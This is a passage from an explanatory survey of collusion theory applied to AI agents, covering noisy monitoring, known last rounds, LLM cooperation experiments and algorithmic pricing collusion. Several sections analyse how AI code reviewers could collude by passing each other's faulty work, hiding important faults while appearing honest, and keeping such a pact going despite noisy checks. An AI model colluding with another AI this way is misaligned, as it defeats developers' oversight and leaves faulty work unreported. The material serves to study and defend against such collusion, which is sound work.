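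So variety among cases can strengthen collusion, but only if each reviewer knows that it is dealing with the same partner in both kinds of case. Drexler's proposal to use models that carry no memory from one problem to the next would remove the threat. Dorner suggests that the efficiency of algorithms might let firms punish each other across markets in ways that are hard to detect.

### Averaging many noisy signals

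Many cases also provide more evidence. The earlier signal, which turns bad 10% of the time when both agents cooperate and 20% when one defects, was too weak to make punishing both agents worthwhile.

Now suppose the agents handle n cases in every round and see a separate signal for each. They punish each other in all the cases if the number of bad signals reaches some limit. The punishment has to be large enough to deter an agent from defecting in just one case, which is the hardest deviation to detect. The table shows how much the agents lose from mistaken punishments, and the lowest discount factor at which the threat of permanent defection is enough to deter defection in a single case.

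| Cases per round | Bad signals that trigger punishment | Cost of mistakes per case and round | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.00 | none is high enough |
| 10 | 3 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.26 | 0.79 |

With 100 cases, the agents expect about 10 bad signals if both cooperate and about 20 if one of them always defects. They get 16 or more bad signals in only 4% of rounds when both cooperate, compared with 87% when one always defects. They keep 2.74 of the 3 points per case that cooperation earns, even though each signal is as unreliable as before.

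Hitoshi Matsushima proved a general result of this kind in 2001. If firms compete in enough markets at once, they can collude almost as well with noisy signals as they could if they saw every move. This is a strong reason to doubt that noise will keep a developer's AI systems from colluding when they review thousands of one another's outputs.

But averaging works only if the errors in different cases are largely independent. If one faulty log produces all 100 signals, they give no more information than one. The agents also must not see any signals until all the cases are finished, as with the mediator's two-round blocks.

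### One rule for every case

Customisation hinders collusion if agents need a separate understanding for each case and can't compare conduct across cases. If a simple rule covers all the cases and they can compare conduct, having many cases is more likely to help them collude.

Some forms of collusion rely on a simple rule. Two sellers can agree, or come to expect, that each will leave the other's existing customers alone. They then don't need to match thousands of personal prices, and each can see when it loses a customer. Likewise, two code reviewers can follow the rule "never report your partner" for every code change, however different the changes are.

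A pact is harder to follow when the reviewers also have to look honest. To report enough faults to satisfy the developer while hiding the ones that matter, they need the same view of which faults matter, and those faults may differ from one piece of code to the next.

Comparing conduct is even harder when cases vary in difficulty. Suppose that when both agents cooperate, signals turn bad 10% of the time in easy rounds and 20% in hard rounds, and that a defection in an easy round also raises the rate to 20%. In a round of 100 cases, agents that can't tell easy rounds from hard ones would see about 20 bad signals whether the round was hard or someone had defected in an easy one. With 10,000 cases, they would see about 2,000 and still wouldn't know whether someone had defected.

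A capable model may be able to solve this problem by estimating how strict a fair reviewer would have been in each case and comparing that with what its partner did. Its estimates could be quite rough, because random errors average out over many cases. Errors that are consistently in one direction would not average out, so the model might still mistake an unusually hard set of cases for a betrayal.

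## Does a known last round make cooperation unravel?

Two agents that know which round is the last should never cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, according to standard theory. Suppose the two AI reviewers from the first example review each other's work exactly ten times, and both know this. As before, each gets 3 if both pass the other's faulty work and 1 if both report it. A lone reporter gets 5 and its partner gets 0. Backward induction then goes like this:

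1. In round 10, reporting earns more whatever the other reviewer does, and no later round remains in which to punish it. Both report.
2. In round 9, both know that they will report in round 10 whatever happens now. Leniency can't earn them anything later, so both report in round 9 too.
3. The same reasoning then applies to round 8, and so on back to round 1.

Each reviewer ends up with 10 points instead of 30. Greater patience doesn't help, because no equilibrium of this ten-round game includes cooperation at any discount factor.

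However, an agent can lose much more by defecting too early than by defecting too late. Suppose its partner will cooperate until round 10 and then defect, or defect earlier if the agent does. The agent's best reply is to start defecting in round 9, which earns it 30 points. Waiting until round 10 earns it 28, and starting in round 5 earns it only 22. In general, an agent that defects too late loses at most 3 points, while one that defects too early loses 2 points for every round it is early. An agent that doubts whether its partner has reasoned all the way back to round 1 therefore has good reason to cooperate at first.

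### When cooperation survives a known end

Backward induction works here because the last round has only one equilibrium. This can change if each reviewer has a third option, to withdraw from the review. If both withdraw, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −3. Both reporting is still an equilibrium of a single round, but so is both withdrawing, because a reviewer who stayed in alone would get −3 instead of −2.

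The reviewers can now make a credible threat. They pass each other's work for nine rounds and both report in round 10, but if anyone reports early, they both withdraw in every remaining round. A reviewer who reports in round 9 gains 2 points but loses 3 in round 10, by getting −2 instead of 1. Patient reviewers therefore stay lenient for nine rounds and earn 28 points each. In 1985 Jean-Pierre Benoit and Vijay Krishna proved a general version of this result. If a game has several one-shot equilibria and each player prefers some of them to others, then under mild conditions a long enough finite repetition allows nearly everything the folk theorem allows.

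A panel whose members earn points for agreeing with the majority may well be in this position. If the members prefer one unanimous verdict to another, they can use the worse one as a punishment, so a fixed last round gives the developer little protection.

David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 that doubt about the other agent's motives can also sustain cooperation. In a simplified version of their argument, both agents know that agent 1 is selfish, but agent 1 thinks there is a 10% chance that agent 2 always follows permanent retaliation. If it does, agent 2 will cooperate even in the last round unless somebody has defected.

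With n rounds left, agent 1 can earn at most 5 now and 1 in each later round by defecting, or n + 4 in total. If it instead cooperates until agent 2 defects, it earns 3n from the retaliating type and at least n − 1 from a selfish one. Cooperating is certain to be better if

0.1 × 3n + 0.9 × (n − 1) > n + 4,

which holds when at least 25 rounds remain. A selfish agent 2 would then cooperate as well, because defecting early would reveal its type and end a profitable arrangement. In a game of 100 rounds, both therefore cooperate for at least the first 75, and in a game of 1,000 rounds for at least the first 975. The length of the risky period at the end depends on how much doubt there is, but not on the length of the game. In a ten-round game, this calculation only guarantees that agent 1 starts by cooperating if the chance of the retaliating type is above about 24%.

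The agents may also be unsure when the game will end. In 1999 Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can survive even if the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin and almost always know it exactly. A remote possibility that they don't share this knowledge is enough. Slight doubt about what the other player knew prevented coordination in the electronic mail game, but here it makes cooperation possible. So a developer who wants to use backward induction to prevent collusion has to make the end common knowledge, which is difficult if the agents suspect that someone might extend the project or pair them again later.

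### People learn to defect earlier, but slowly

In 2018, Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel combined data from earlier experiments on the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma with data from a new experiment. They found that people initially cooperate more when the payoffs and the length of the game make cooperation more valuable, although backward induction implies that neither should matter.

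With experience, most players settled on a simple strategy of cooperating with a cooperative partner up to some round and defecting from then on. Among pairs that managed to cooperate, the first defection came earlier as players gained experience. People therefore move in the direction that backward induction predicts, but they learn to do so by playing many games, not by working out the argument in advance.

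The unravelling may also stop partway. In 2017 Andrew Mao and colleagues had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games each over 20 weekdays. The first defection in a game came earlier and earlier for about a week, and then its timing stabilised. Roughly 40% of the players kept cooperating until a partner defected, even though this earned them fewer points. The researchers' learning model suggests that a large enough minority of such players can stop the unravelling permanently.

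### Three patterns among language models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) has the most detailed data on how language models behave near a known end. The study covered 25 models from seven developers. Its ten-round cooperation games included four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and several games about shared resources. The prompt stated the number of rounds and gave the full history of play. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

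| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 treated the last round like any other, cooperating 57% of the time. Affonso cites earlier research in which people cooperated in 10% to 20% of final rounds. The 57% probably understates how cooperative Opus was towards a willing partner, because Opus and the other most capable models played only against fixed programs, some of which defected a lot. Over all rounds, Opus cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. If it responded the same way in round 10, the last round, a rate of 57% would mean that about six in ten opponents had cooperated in round 9.

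Affonso suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake, since it mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in its written reasoning even in the last round. But the experiment can't rule out that Opus just didn't apply backward induction.

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and always defected in the tenth. This is the best possible play against many of the opponents it faced, though it might look like backward induction that stopped after one step. Suppose an opponent responds to any defection by defecting for the rest of the game. With the payoffs above, an agent facing it earns 30 by always cooperating, 32 by defecting only in the last round, and 14 by defecting throughout, as full backward induction prescribes.

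GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated, as the theory predicts for games with a known end. But the model may not have been reacting to the end, since it cooperated only 2% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated. Every game had a stated length, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have behaved differently in an open-ended game.

If two reviewers behaved like Gemini 3 Pro, they would pass each other's faulty work for nine rounds and report it in the tenth. A report in that round might at least prompt the developer to recheck the earlier nine. Reviewers like Opus might not report each other even once. Because models like Opus exist, a selfish AI agent can't be sure that its partner will defect at the end, which makes the doubt in the 1982 argument realistic.

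These figures are rough because Affonso ran only one trial of each combination of game and opponent for the most capable models, and the percentages pool different games. All the models in the table have successors, and cooperation has changed unpredictably from one generation to the next. Over all rounds, the cooperation rate fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. A developer would have to test the specific models it plans to use.

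### Do models respond to how long the game will last?

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) varied the horizon to test whether it affects how models play. It used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and are small by current standards. Four agents each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent, so a selfish agent should contribute nothing, but if everyone contributes everything, they each earn 32 tokens instead of 20.

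People who played this game for ten rounds reduced their contributions by about 0.9 tokens per round. On average, models of every size increased theirs slightly. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more per round when told there was an 80% chance of another round than when told there would be ten rounds. But when told "This is the final round", it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings. The smaller models' contributions didn't change with what they were told about the game's length.

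Teo concludes that the largest model associates open-ended games with more cooperation but doesn't reason back from the end. This fits Affonso's results if backward induction, or at least its first step, appears only in more capable models. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 4.6 is far more capable than any Qwen 2.5 model and also kept cooperating.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and instructed each to maximise its own points. Across four games, the models achieved on average only 7% of the possible gain from cooperation in a single round, but 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partners. In a separate test with the prisoner's dilemma, varying the chance of another round between 70%, 80% and 90% made little difference.

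That result is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. In CoopEval's version of the game, players each get 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3. The threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation if the probability of another round is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5, and all three probabilities tested are well above this. A stronger test would include probabilities below 0.5, where cooperation should collapse if the models respond to incentives.

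CoopEval does show that the models distinguish between one round and many. Using each pair of reviewers only once therefore looks more promising for a developer than announcing when a long series will end, though copies of the same model may cooperate even in a single round. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced lower-scoring ones. When the games were repeated, this raised the average to 99% of the possible gain. Developers who select agents for their scores in open-ended interactions may therefore end up with agents that are better at colluding.

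A model can also defect for reasons unrelated to the last round. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, in a 30-round prisoner's dilemma. The model sometimes estimated the chance p that its opponent would cooperate, calculated that defecting earns 4p + 1 and cooperating only 3p, and chose to defect. This calculation is correct for a single round but ignores how the opponent will react in later rounds. GPT-5 Nano may have defected for the same reason.

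Jung and colleagues also looked for the slow unravelling seen in people. They put five copies of a model in a group, had every pair play ten rounds, and repeated this over several episodes. The prompt gave the exact number of rounds and anonymous records of earlier episodes. People typically cooperate first and defect later, but the five small models tested did not always do so. Cooperation sometimes broke down in other ways, such as alternating between cooperation and defection or defecting early at random, so the round of the first defection indicated unravelling less clearly than it does in people.

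In another version, the prompt told two of the five agents to keep cooperating and not to exploit the final rounds. Among models trained to reason step by step, the other three agents' cooperation rose by about 9 percentage points, and they first defected 0.6 rounds later. Among models without this training, the three agents' cooperation fell by about 10 points. A few committed cooperators may therefore stabilise groups of AI agents, as they did groups of people, but the effect depends on the model.

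### A last round that nobody announced

An experiment is weak evidence about backward induction if the models don't know when the game ends. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, corrected this mistake in their own earlier work. They had seven models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma in which the players could make promises, and first compared the results with the prediction that rational players always defect. When they checked the transcripts, they found that the prompt gave the current round number but not the total. The models were therefore playing an open-ended game, so their cooperation was consistent with the theory.

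The correction also removed an apparent decline in cooperation. Some models had used up their word limit on hidden reasoning and returned an empty answer, which the software recorded as a defection. This happened in 1,498 of Kimi K2's 1,920 moves. Cooperation seemed to fall to 76% when the empty answers were included, but it stayed between 89% and 95% through round 15 among valid answers. Anyone who knew the true length of the game could easily have mistaken the recorded decline for unravelling.

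### Pricing agents that collude before a deadline

Learning algorithms can collude before a fixed deadline without any human text to imitate. Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, simulated two airlines that each had a limited number of seats to sell over 20 periods, after which the market reset. By backward induction, the sellers should compete in every period.

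The researchers trained pairs of agents with one of two standard methods, DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) or PPO (which adjusts an agent's strategy directly). With both methods, the agents first learned to compete and then gradually raised their prices together. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, the PPO agents reached 0.43 and the DQN agents 0.23. Over most of the training, the agents colluded more as they gained experience, whereas experienced human players tend to defect earlier.

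Within each selling season, the DQN agents raised their prices step by step and then both cut them near the end. They had learned that nobody can punish a late price cut, but they still colluded in earlier periods. Friedrich and colleagues think that agents learning by trial and error are unlikely to discover the full backward induction argument.

The DQN agents punished price cuts by cutting their own prices. In the middle of the season, they undercut the rival only slightly and soon returned to high prices, but near the end they punished more harshly. Mild punishment was enough to remove the gain from cheating: when the researchers forced one agent to cut its price in the first or ninth period, that agent roughly broke even on the cut over the season, and its rival lost only 0.2% of its profit.

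Hiding the time or the rival's remaining seats from the agents did little to prevent collusion. A shorter season reduced collusion, probably because the agents had less time to punish each other.

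## Do learning algorithms stop colluding when signals are noisy or prices are many?

The folk theorem and the limits on it describe agents that know the game and can work out how a deviation would affect their payoffs. Pricing algorithms often start with no knowledge of demand or their rivals, and learn by trial and error. They might therefore fail to collude where theory allows it, or end up with high prices that, in theory, no threat could sustain.

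### How Q-learning became linked to collusion

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table with a row for each situation it can be in and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate of the total future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each round, the algorithm updates the cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the next situation).

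The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest result gets, and δ is the discount factor. The algorithm usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes explores by picking one at random. Exploration normally becomes rarer over time.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated pairs of Q-learning algorithms that set prices for competing products and could see each other's last price. Nobody had programmed them to collude, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price and to punish price cuts for a limited time. Researchers usually report such results as a profit gain, on the same scale from competitive to monopoly profit as in the earlier pricing simulations:

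Δ = (π − π_C) / (π_M − π_C).

Here π is a seller's average profit, π_C is its profit under competition, and π_M is its profit under full collusion. In the 2020 simulations, the gain averaged 85%.

The algorithms needed about a million rounds to learn to collude. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, explains why. With 15 possible prices per seller, there are 225 situations and 3,375 cells, and visiting each cell 20 times takes at least 67,500 rounds. But a seller can't learn to collude with a rival that is still pricing at random, because that rival never punishes anything. So most of the useful learning happens only after exploration has become rare. If sellers change prices every hour, a million rounds take more than a century.

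Real sellers may reach collusive prices faster. Frick cites a study of German petrol stations in which profit margins rose by almost a third over a couple of years when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Margins did not change significantly when only one station adopted them.

### Price wars between algorithms

The 2020 algorithms observed every price. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) tested algorithms with less information. As in Green and Porter's model, two firms chose how much to produce and observed only the last market price. That price equalled a demand level, either 290 or 310 with equal probability, minus total output. Each firm would produce 100 units under competition and 75 under full collusion.

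The algorithms remembered only one round, so they couldn't count how long a price war had lasted. Under a rule such as "produce 100 after any low price", a price war would never end, because producing 100 keeps the price low. On average, they learned to respond to a low price by raising output, but by less than it would have taken to keep the price that low.

Suppose demand is 300, the price is demand minus total output, and each of two firms produces 80 units plus a quarter of however far the last price fell below 140. If the price drops to 120, both produce 85 and the price rises to 130. They then produce 82.5 each, and the price rises to 135. The punishment halves each round, and the firms can tell from the current price how much of it is left.

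These price wars broke out after weak demand as well as after cheating, as Green and Porter's theory predicts. The table shows the average profit gain over 1,000 runs. In the version with large shocks, demand varied between 250 and 350.

| | No demand shocks | Small shocks | Large shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms see each other's output | 84% | 80% | 84% |
| Firms see only the price | 90% | 76% | 72% |

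Without shocks, firms that saw only the price did better than firms that saw each other's output, perhaps because their smaller tables were easier to fill. Small shocks lowered the gain by 13 points for firms that saw only the price and by 4 points for the others, so Calzolari and colleagues attribute about 9 points of the drop to imperfect monitoring. The same calculation gives about 18 points for large shocks. Noise therefore weakened collusion but left most of it in place. Adding firms had a similar effect. With small shocks, the gain was 73% for three firms and 67% for four.

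The algorithms had solved the selection problem only for the partner they trained with. When the researchers paired each one with a new partner and turned exploration off, the profit gain fell from 75% to about 40%. It rose back above 60% within a few thousand rounds, far faster than in the original learning. Changing partners therefore disrupts this kind of collusion only briefly if the new partners stay together.

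Calzolari and colleagues show that the algorithms retaliated, but they don't report whether a cheater lost more from the retaliation than it gained by cheating. This matters because other trained Q-learning agents have undercut an opponent even when the punishment was permanent.

### High profits where threats cannot work

More noise can make threats useless without bringing profits down to the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated Q-learning traders who know what an asset is worth. They profit from the gap between its value and its price, but their own orders narrow that gap. The traders earn most as a group if they all place small orders, although each could gain by placing a larger one. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, which moves the price at random.

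When this noise was low and enough of the other investors ignored news about the asset's value, the algorithms learned price triggers. A suspicious price led them all to trade aggressively, which cut everyone's profits. Dou and colleagues prove that rational traders cannot sustain collusion this way when noise is high, because the price then reveals too little about anyone's orders. In their high-noise simulations, the algorithms learned no price triggers, but they still placed smaller orders than competitive traders would and earned more.

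The cause was a bias in how the algorithms learned. Random price movements affect a large order more than a small one, so the profit from bold trading is less predictable. A simplified example with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs shows why this matters. If a trader's partner trades cautiously, trading cautiously too earns 3 every time. Because of noise, trading boldly earns either 26 or −16 with equal probability, an average of 5. The algorithm considers only immediate profit, gives the latest result a weight of α = 0.1, and starts with the correct estimates of 3 and 5.

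1. The algorithm trades boldly, because 5 is more than 3.
2. If it gets −16, its estimate for bold trading falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−16) = 2.9. That is below 3, so it switches to cautious trading.
3. It now has no new results from bold trading, so nothing corrects the estimate of 2.9.
4. If it gets 26 instead, the estimate rises to 7.1. The algorithm keeps trading boldly, and later results correct this overestimate. But two bad results in a row would then take the estimate down to 2.7, and a bad enough run will come eventually.

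The algorithm corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Exploration occasionally leads it to try bold trading again, but a later run of bad luck makes it stop, and exploration becomes rarer over time. If this happens to both traders, each earns 3 instead of the 1 they would get by both trading boldly, even though neither is threatening the other.

If there were less noise, so that bold trading earned 4 or 6, the estimate could never fall below 4 and the algorithm would keep trading boldly. Lowering the learning rate to α = 0.001 would also help, because the estimate would typically be off by only about 0.5 and would rarely drop below 3. Dou and colleagues likewise found that profits from this bias grew with the learning rate.

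Both outcomes count as collusion under the paper's definition, which requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each trader could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Only the price triggers would count under the game-theoretic definition, which requires an equilibrium sustained by rewards and punishments. The simulations took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle, so traders could hardly reach these outcomes by learning in a live market, though they might by training in a simulated one.

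### Do more prices make a difference?

Calzolari and colleagues also let firms choose among 27 output levels instead of 15, over a wider range. The profit gain was about 80%, slightly higher than with 15 levels.

*Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2024) compares four algorithms, each playing against copies of itself, in three kinds of market. The algorithms are Q-learning; DQN and PPO, the two methods from the airline simulations; and soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains one neural network to set prices and another to judge them. Q-learning ran for 2 million rounds and the others for 200,000. The table shows the share of 50 runs that ended in collusion.

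| Algorithm | Possible prices | Cheaper seller takes all | Limited capacity | Differing products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 15 | 68% | 94% | 52% |
| DQN | 15 | 36% | 100% | 62% |
| PPO | 15 | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| PPO | Continuous | 54% | 100% | 24% |
| SAC | Continuous | 84% | 98% | 80% |

In the other runs, the sellers either competed or settled on clearly different prices. Q-learning never reached the competitive outcome in any market.

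The two PPO rows give the cleanest test of how the number of prices affects collusion. Collusion was much rarer with continuous prices in two of the three markets, but this may partly reflect how Deng and colleagues count it. They require only that the two prices end up close together and average more than 5% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price.

In the market where the cheaper seller makes all the sales, costs are zero and the monopoly price is 0.5. With 15 evenly spaced prices from 0 to 1, the lowest price above zero is about 0.07. Two sellers that both charge 0.07 have no reason to undercut each other, because the only lower price is zero. This is ordinary competition on a coarse grid, but it counts as collusion because the price is 14% of the way from zero to the monopoly price.

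The SAC results also show that algorithms can collude when prices are continuous. Frick tested a version of SAC with continuous prices in the market used in the 2020 simulations. Across 100 runs of 50,000 rounds each, the profit gain averaged about 30% and ranged from 10% to 60%. This was below the 85% that Q-learning achieved, but collusion emerged about 20 times faster. Even so, 50,000 rounds would take nearly six years if prices changed hourly.

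Frick then tested whether threats supported these prices by forcing one seller to switch, for a single round, to the price that would earn it the most in that round. The deviation was unprofitable in 36% of tests. This is not the share of runs that colluded, because the figure was even higher, at 41%, after only 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to competitive and there was little to gain by deviating. In the final test, profitable deviations typically raised profits by only hundredths of a percent.

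When a deviation was unprofitable, the other seller cut its price in the next round, and the two then raised their prices together in small steps. With three sellers, the average profit gain fell to about 25%, and the share of deviations that were unprofitable fell to 30%.

A continuous price range has infinitely many options, so two sellers choosing at random would never match exactly, but they don't need to. Prices have an order, and sellers of differentiated products keep most of the gain from collusion if their prices are close. Neural networks also generalise from one price to nearby ones, so they don't need to try each price. The 1/m calculation applies to options that are unrelated to one another, so it fits prices poorly.

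### Algorithms that cannot see their rivals

Algorithms can also end up with high prices when they have no information about a rival and so can't punish it. In *The Illusion of Collusion*, Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026) had bandit algorithms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. These algorithms track only the average payoff from each of their own actions, and they had no information that another player existed.

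What they learn depends on how often their choices match. With the usual payoffs, cooperating earns 3 after a match and 0 otherwise, while defecting earns 1 after a match and 5 otherwise. Let x be the share of an agent's cooperative rounds in which the other agent also cooperates, and y the share of its defecting rounds in which the other also defects. Cooperating then earns 3x on average and defecting earns 5 − 4y, so cooperating looks better if

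3x + 4y > 5.

If both agents choose by independent coin tosses, x and y are both 0.5, and defecting looks better than cooperating (3 versus 1.5). If their choices match 80% of the time, cooperating looks better (2.4 versus 1.8), even though defecting would earn more in any given round.

Two identical algorithms that use no randomness always choose the same action. Each therefore earns either 3, when both cooperate, or 1, when both defect, so they always learn to cooperate. Two algorithms that keep exploring at a fixed random rate never settle on cooperation. If exploration fades over time, they may or may not settle on it. When algorithms experiment at random for a set time and then commit to one action, the chance that both commit to cooperation falls exponentially with the length of the experiment.

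Algorithms can learn to cooperate without being exact copies of each other. Douglas and colleagues simulated 73,000 games between upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithms, a standard non-random type, whose exploration settings differed. The algorithms learned to cooperate in 41% of games. When the settings were the same but one algorithm started up to 99 rounds earlier, they learned to cooperate in 38%.

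A larger action space did not prevent collusion either. In a simulated market with 100 prices between 0 and 10 and a competitive price of 3, identical UCB algorithms learned to charge the maximum. But when demand was noisy, they generally charged less than algorithms that experiment and then commit, because noise gave the two sellers different results and their prices no longer moved together.

Sellers that estimate demand without considering their rivals can make a similar mistake. Suppose a seller's demand is 2.5 minus its own price plus 0.4 times its rival's price. The competitive price is then about 1.56 and the fully collusive price about 2.08. If the rival's price always happens to match its own, the seller observes demand of 2.5 − 0.6 × price. The best price for that demand curve is 2.5/1.2, or about 2.08, so the seller charges the collusive price. If the two prices vary independently,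 the seller correctly estimates how its own price affects demand, and both sellers end up at about 1.56.

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) analyses such sellers when demand is noisy. If every seller keeps making random price changes of a constant size, and these are large enough relative to the rivals' influence on demand, prices converge to the competitive level. If the changes shrink over time, prices can settle at many levels. In simulations, prices mostly settled above the competitive level when both sellers explored on the same schedule, and close to it when one explored much more than the other.

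Wu and Zeevi describe the high prices as "failures to learn" rather than collusion. Sellers that include their rivals' prices in their estimates earn more than sellers that don't, so a firm that leaves them out has a reason to start including them. When all sellers include them, prices become competitive.

### Do better algorithms collude less?

If high prices come from poor learning, better learners should charge less, and Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) found this pattern in *Collusion by mistake*. They show that simple Q-learning algorithms without memory don't learn to cooperate if they keep exploring at a constant rate, but can get stuck cooperating if exploration fades too quickly. In simulations of Q-learning with a one-round memory, more exploration also reduced cooperation. The seeming collusion disappeared with three other types of algorithm, including a neural-network method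 related to SAC. That method also earned more than Q-learning when the two competed, so firms would have a reason to switch to it.

Other results show that an algorithm's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it will collude, at least without knowing the market and the settings. SAC is more advanced than Q-learning, but both Deng and colleagues and Frick found that it still produced high prices. Continuous PPO was the most competitive algorithm in Deng and colleagues' tests, but Frick reports that PPO reached profit gains above 80% in about 5,000 rounds by charging high prices whatever the rival did. When Dou and colleagues let their traders learn which learning rate to use, the traders could all end up with less accurate versions, even though any one of them could have gained by switching to a more accurate one alone.

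### What noise removes

Noise weakens collusion that relies on threats, but its effect on high prices that come from poor learning depends on what the agents are getting wrong. Identical bandits overvalue cooperation because they always make the same choices, and noise in their individual results helps their choices diverge. Dou and colleagues' traders undervalue aggressive trading because of bad luck, which noise increases. More noise lowered these traders' profits when they used price triggers, but raised them when the profits came from the learning bias.

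Another way to tell price triggers from learning bias is to vary how much traders care about the future. Traders that relied on price triggers earned less when they cared less about the future, while the earnings of traders with the learning bias changed little. A more direct test is to force one agent to deviate and see whether the other responds, and whether the response makes the deviation unprofitable.

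The same bias could affect AI reviewers that learn from rewards. Suppose a developer rewards reports of faults but can't verify them reliably, so a correct report sometimes brings a large penalty. Reporting might still earn the highest reward on average, but a few unlucky penalties could teach a reviewer to stay silent, and it would then rarely report often enough to discover its mistake. A second reviewer trained the same way could also fall silent, without any agreement between them. Hiding the reviewers' actions from each other wouldn't help, and noisier rewards could make the problem worse. More reliable verification would help, as would making each reviewer keep trying reports at random, independently of the other.

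## Do language-model agents stop colluding when theory says they should?

Q-learning algorithms need about a million rounds to learn to collude, but language models can do it within a few hundred. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, in the same market as the 2020 Q-learning simulations. Each agent saw both prices for the last 100 rounds and its own sales and profits, and could write plans for later rounds. The prompt told it to maximise long-run profit, but didn't mention collusion or that the competitor was an AI system.

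Prices ended up above the competitive level under both prompts tested. Profits came close to the monopoly level when the prompt repeated that long-run profit was the goal. Prices were lower when the prompt mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. The 2026 version of the paper reports similar results with GPT-5.2, with noise, and with instructions to discount the future.

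### Changing patience, information and the number of sellers

Two similar agents that see each other's prices are well placed to collude. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested conditions less favourable to collusion. They mostly used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, in a similar market. With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the monopoly price was $1.92.

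The agents normally saw up to 100 past rounds of their own prices, sales and profits, plus their rivals' prices, but not the formula for demand. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
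|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
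| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |
| Two patient agents, 32 and 14 billion parameters | $1.78 | 21% |

Prices never settled with the Q-learners or with five agents. For those rows, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, so the average price was probably higher.

Keppo and colleagues compare the results with a model in which sellers punish a detected price cut by competing forever. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, if a partner detects a defection with probability ρ and never raises a false alarm, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 1/(1 + ρ). This minimum is 0.5 if detection is certain and 0.67 if defections are detected half the time. If ρ is 0, no discount factor is high enough. By this logic, collusion should disappear if one seller is short-sighted or can't detect price cuts. In the experiment, prices fell in both cases but stayed above the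 competitive level.

Most of the 10% rise with a short-sighted partner can be explained without collusion. A patient seller in this market should charge about $1.64 against a rival that always makes the best short-run reply to its price, and the rival's best reply is then about $1.55. In a sample run, the two agents charged $1.65 and $1.60. In the sample run where one agent couldn't see its rival's prices, that agent settled on $1.60 and didn't respond to the rival's attempts to raise prices. The rival then undercut it at $1.55. This looks more like a failure to find the best price than collusion.

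The Q-learners had at most 1,000 rounds to adapt. In the 2021 simulations by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, where Q-learners saw only the market price, learners with new partners needed a few thousand rounds to recover more than half of the profit gain they had lost. So the low prices here might not have lasted.

### Three agents charged more than two

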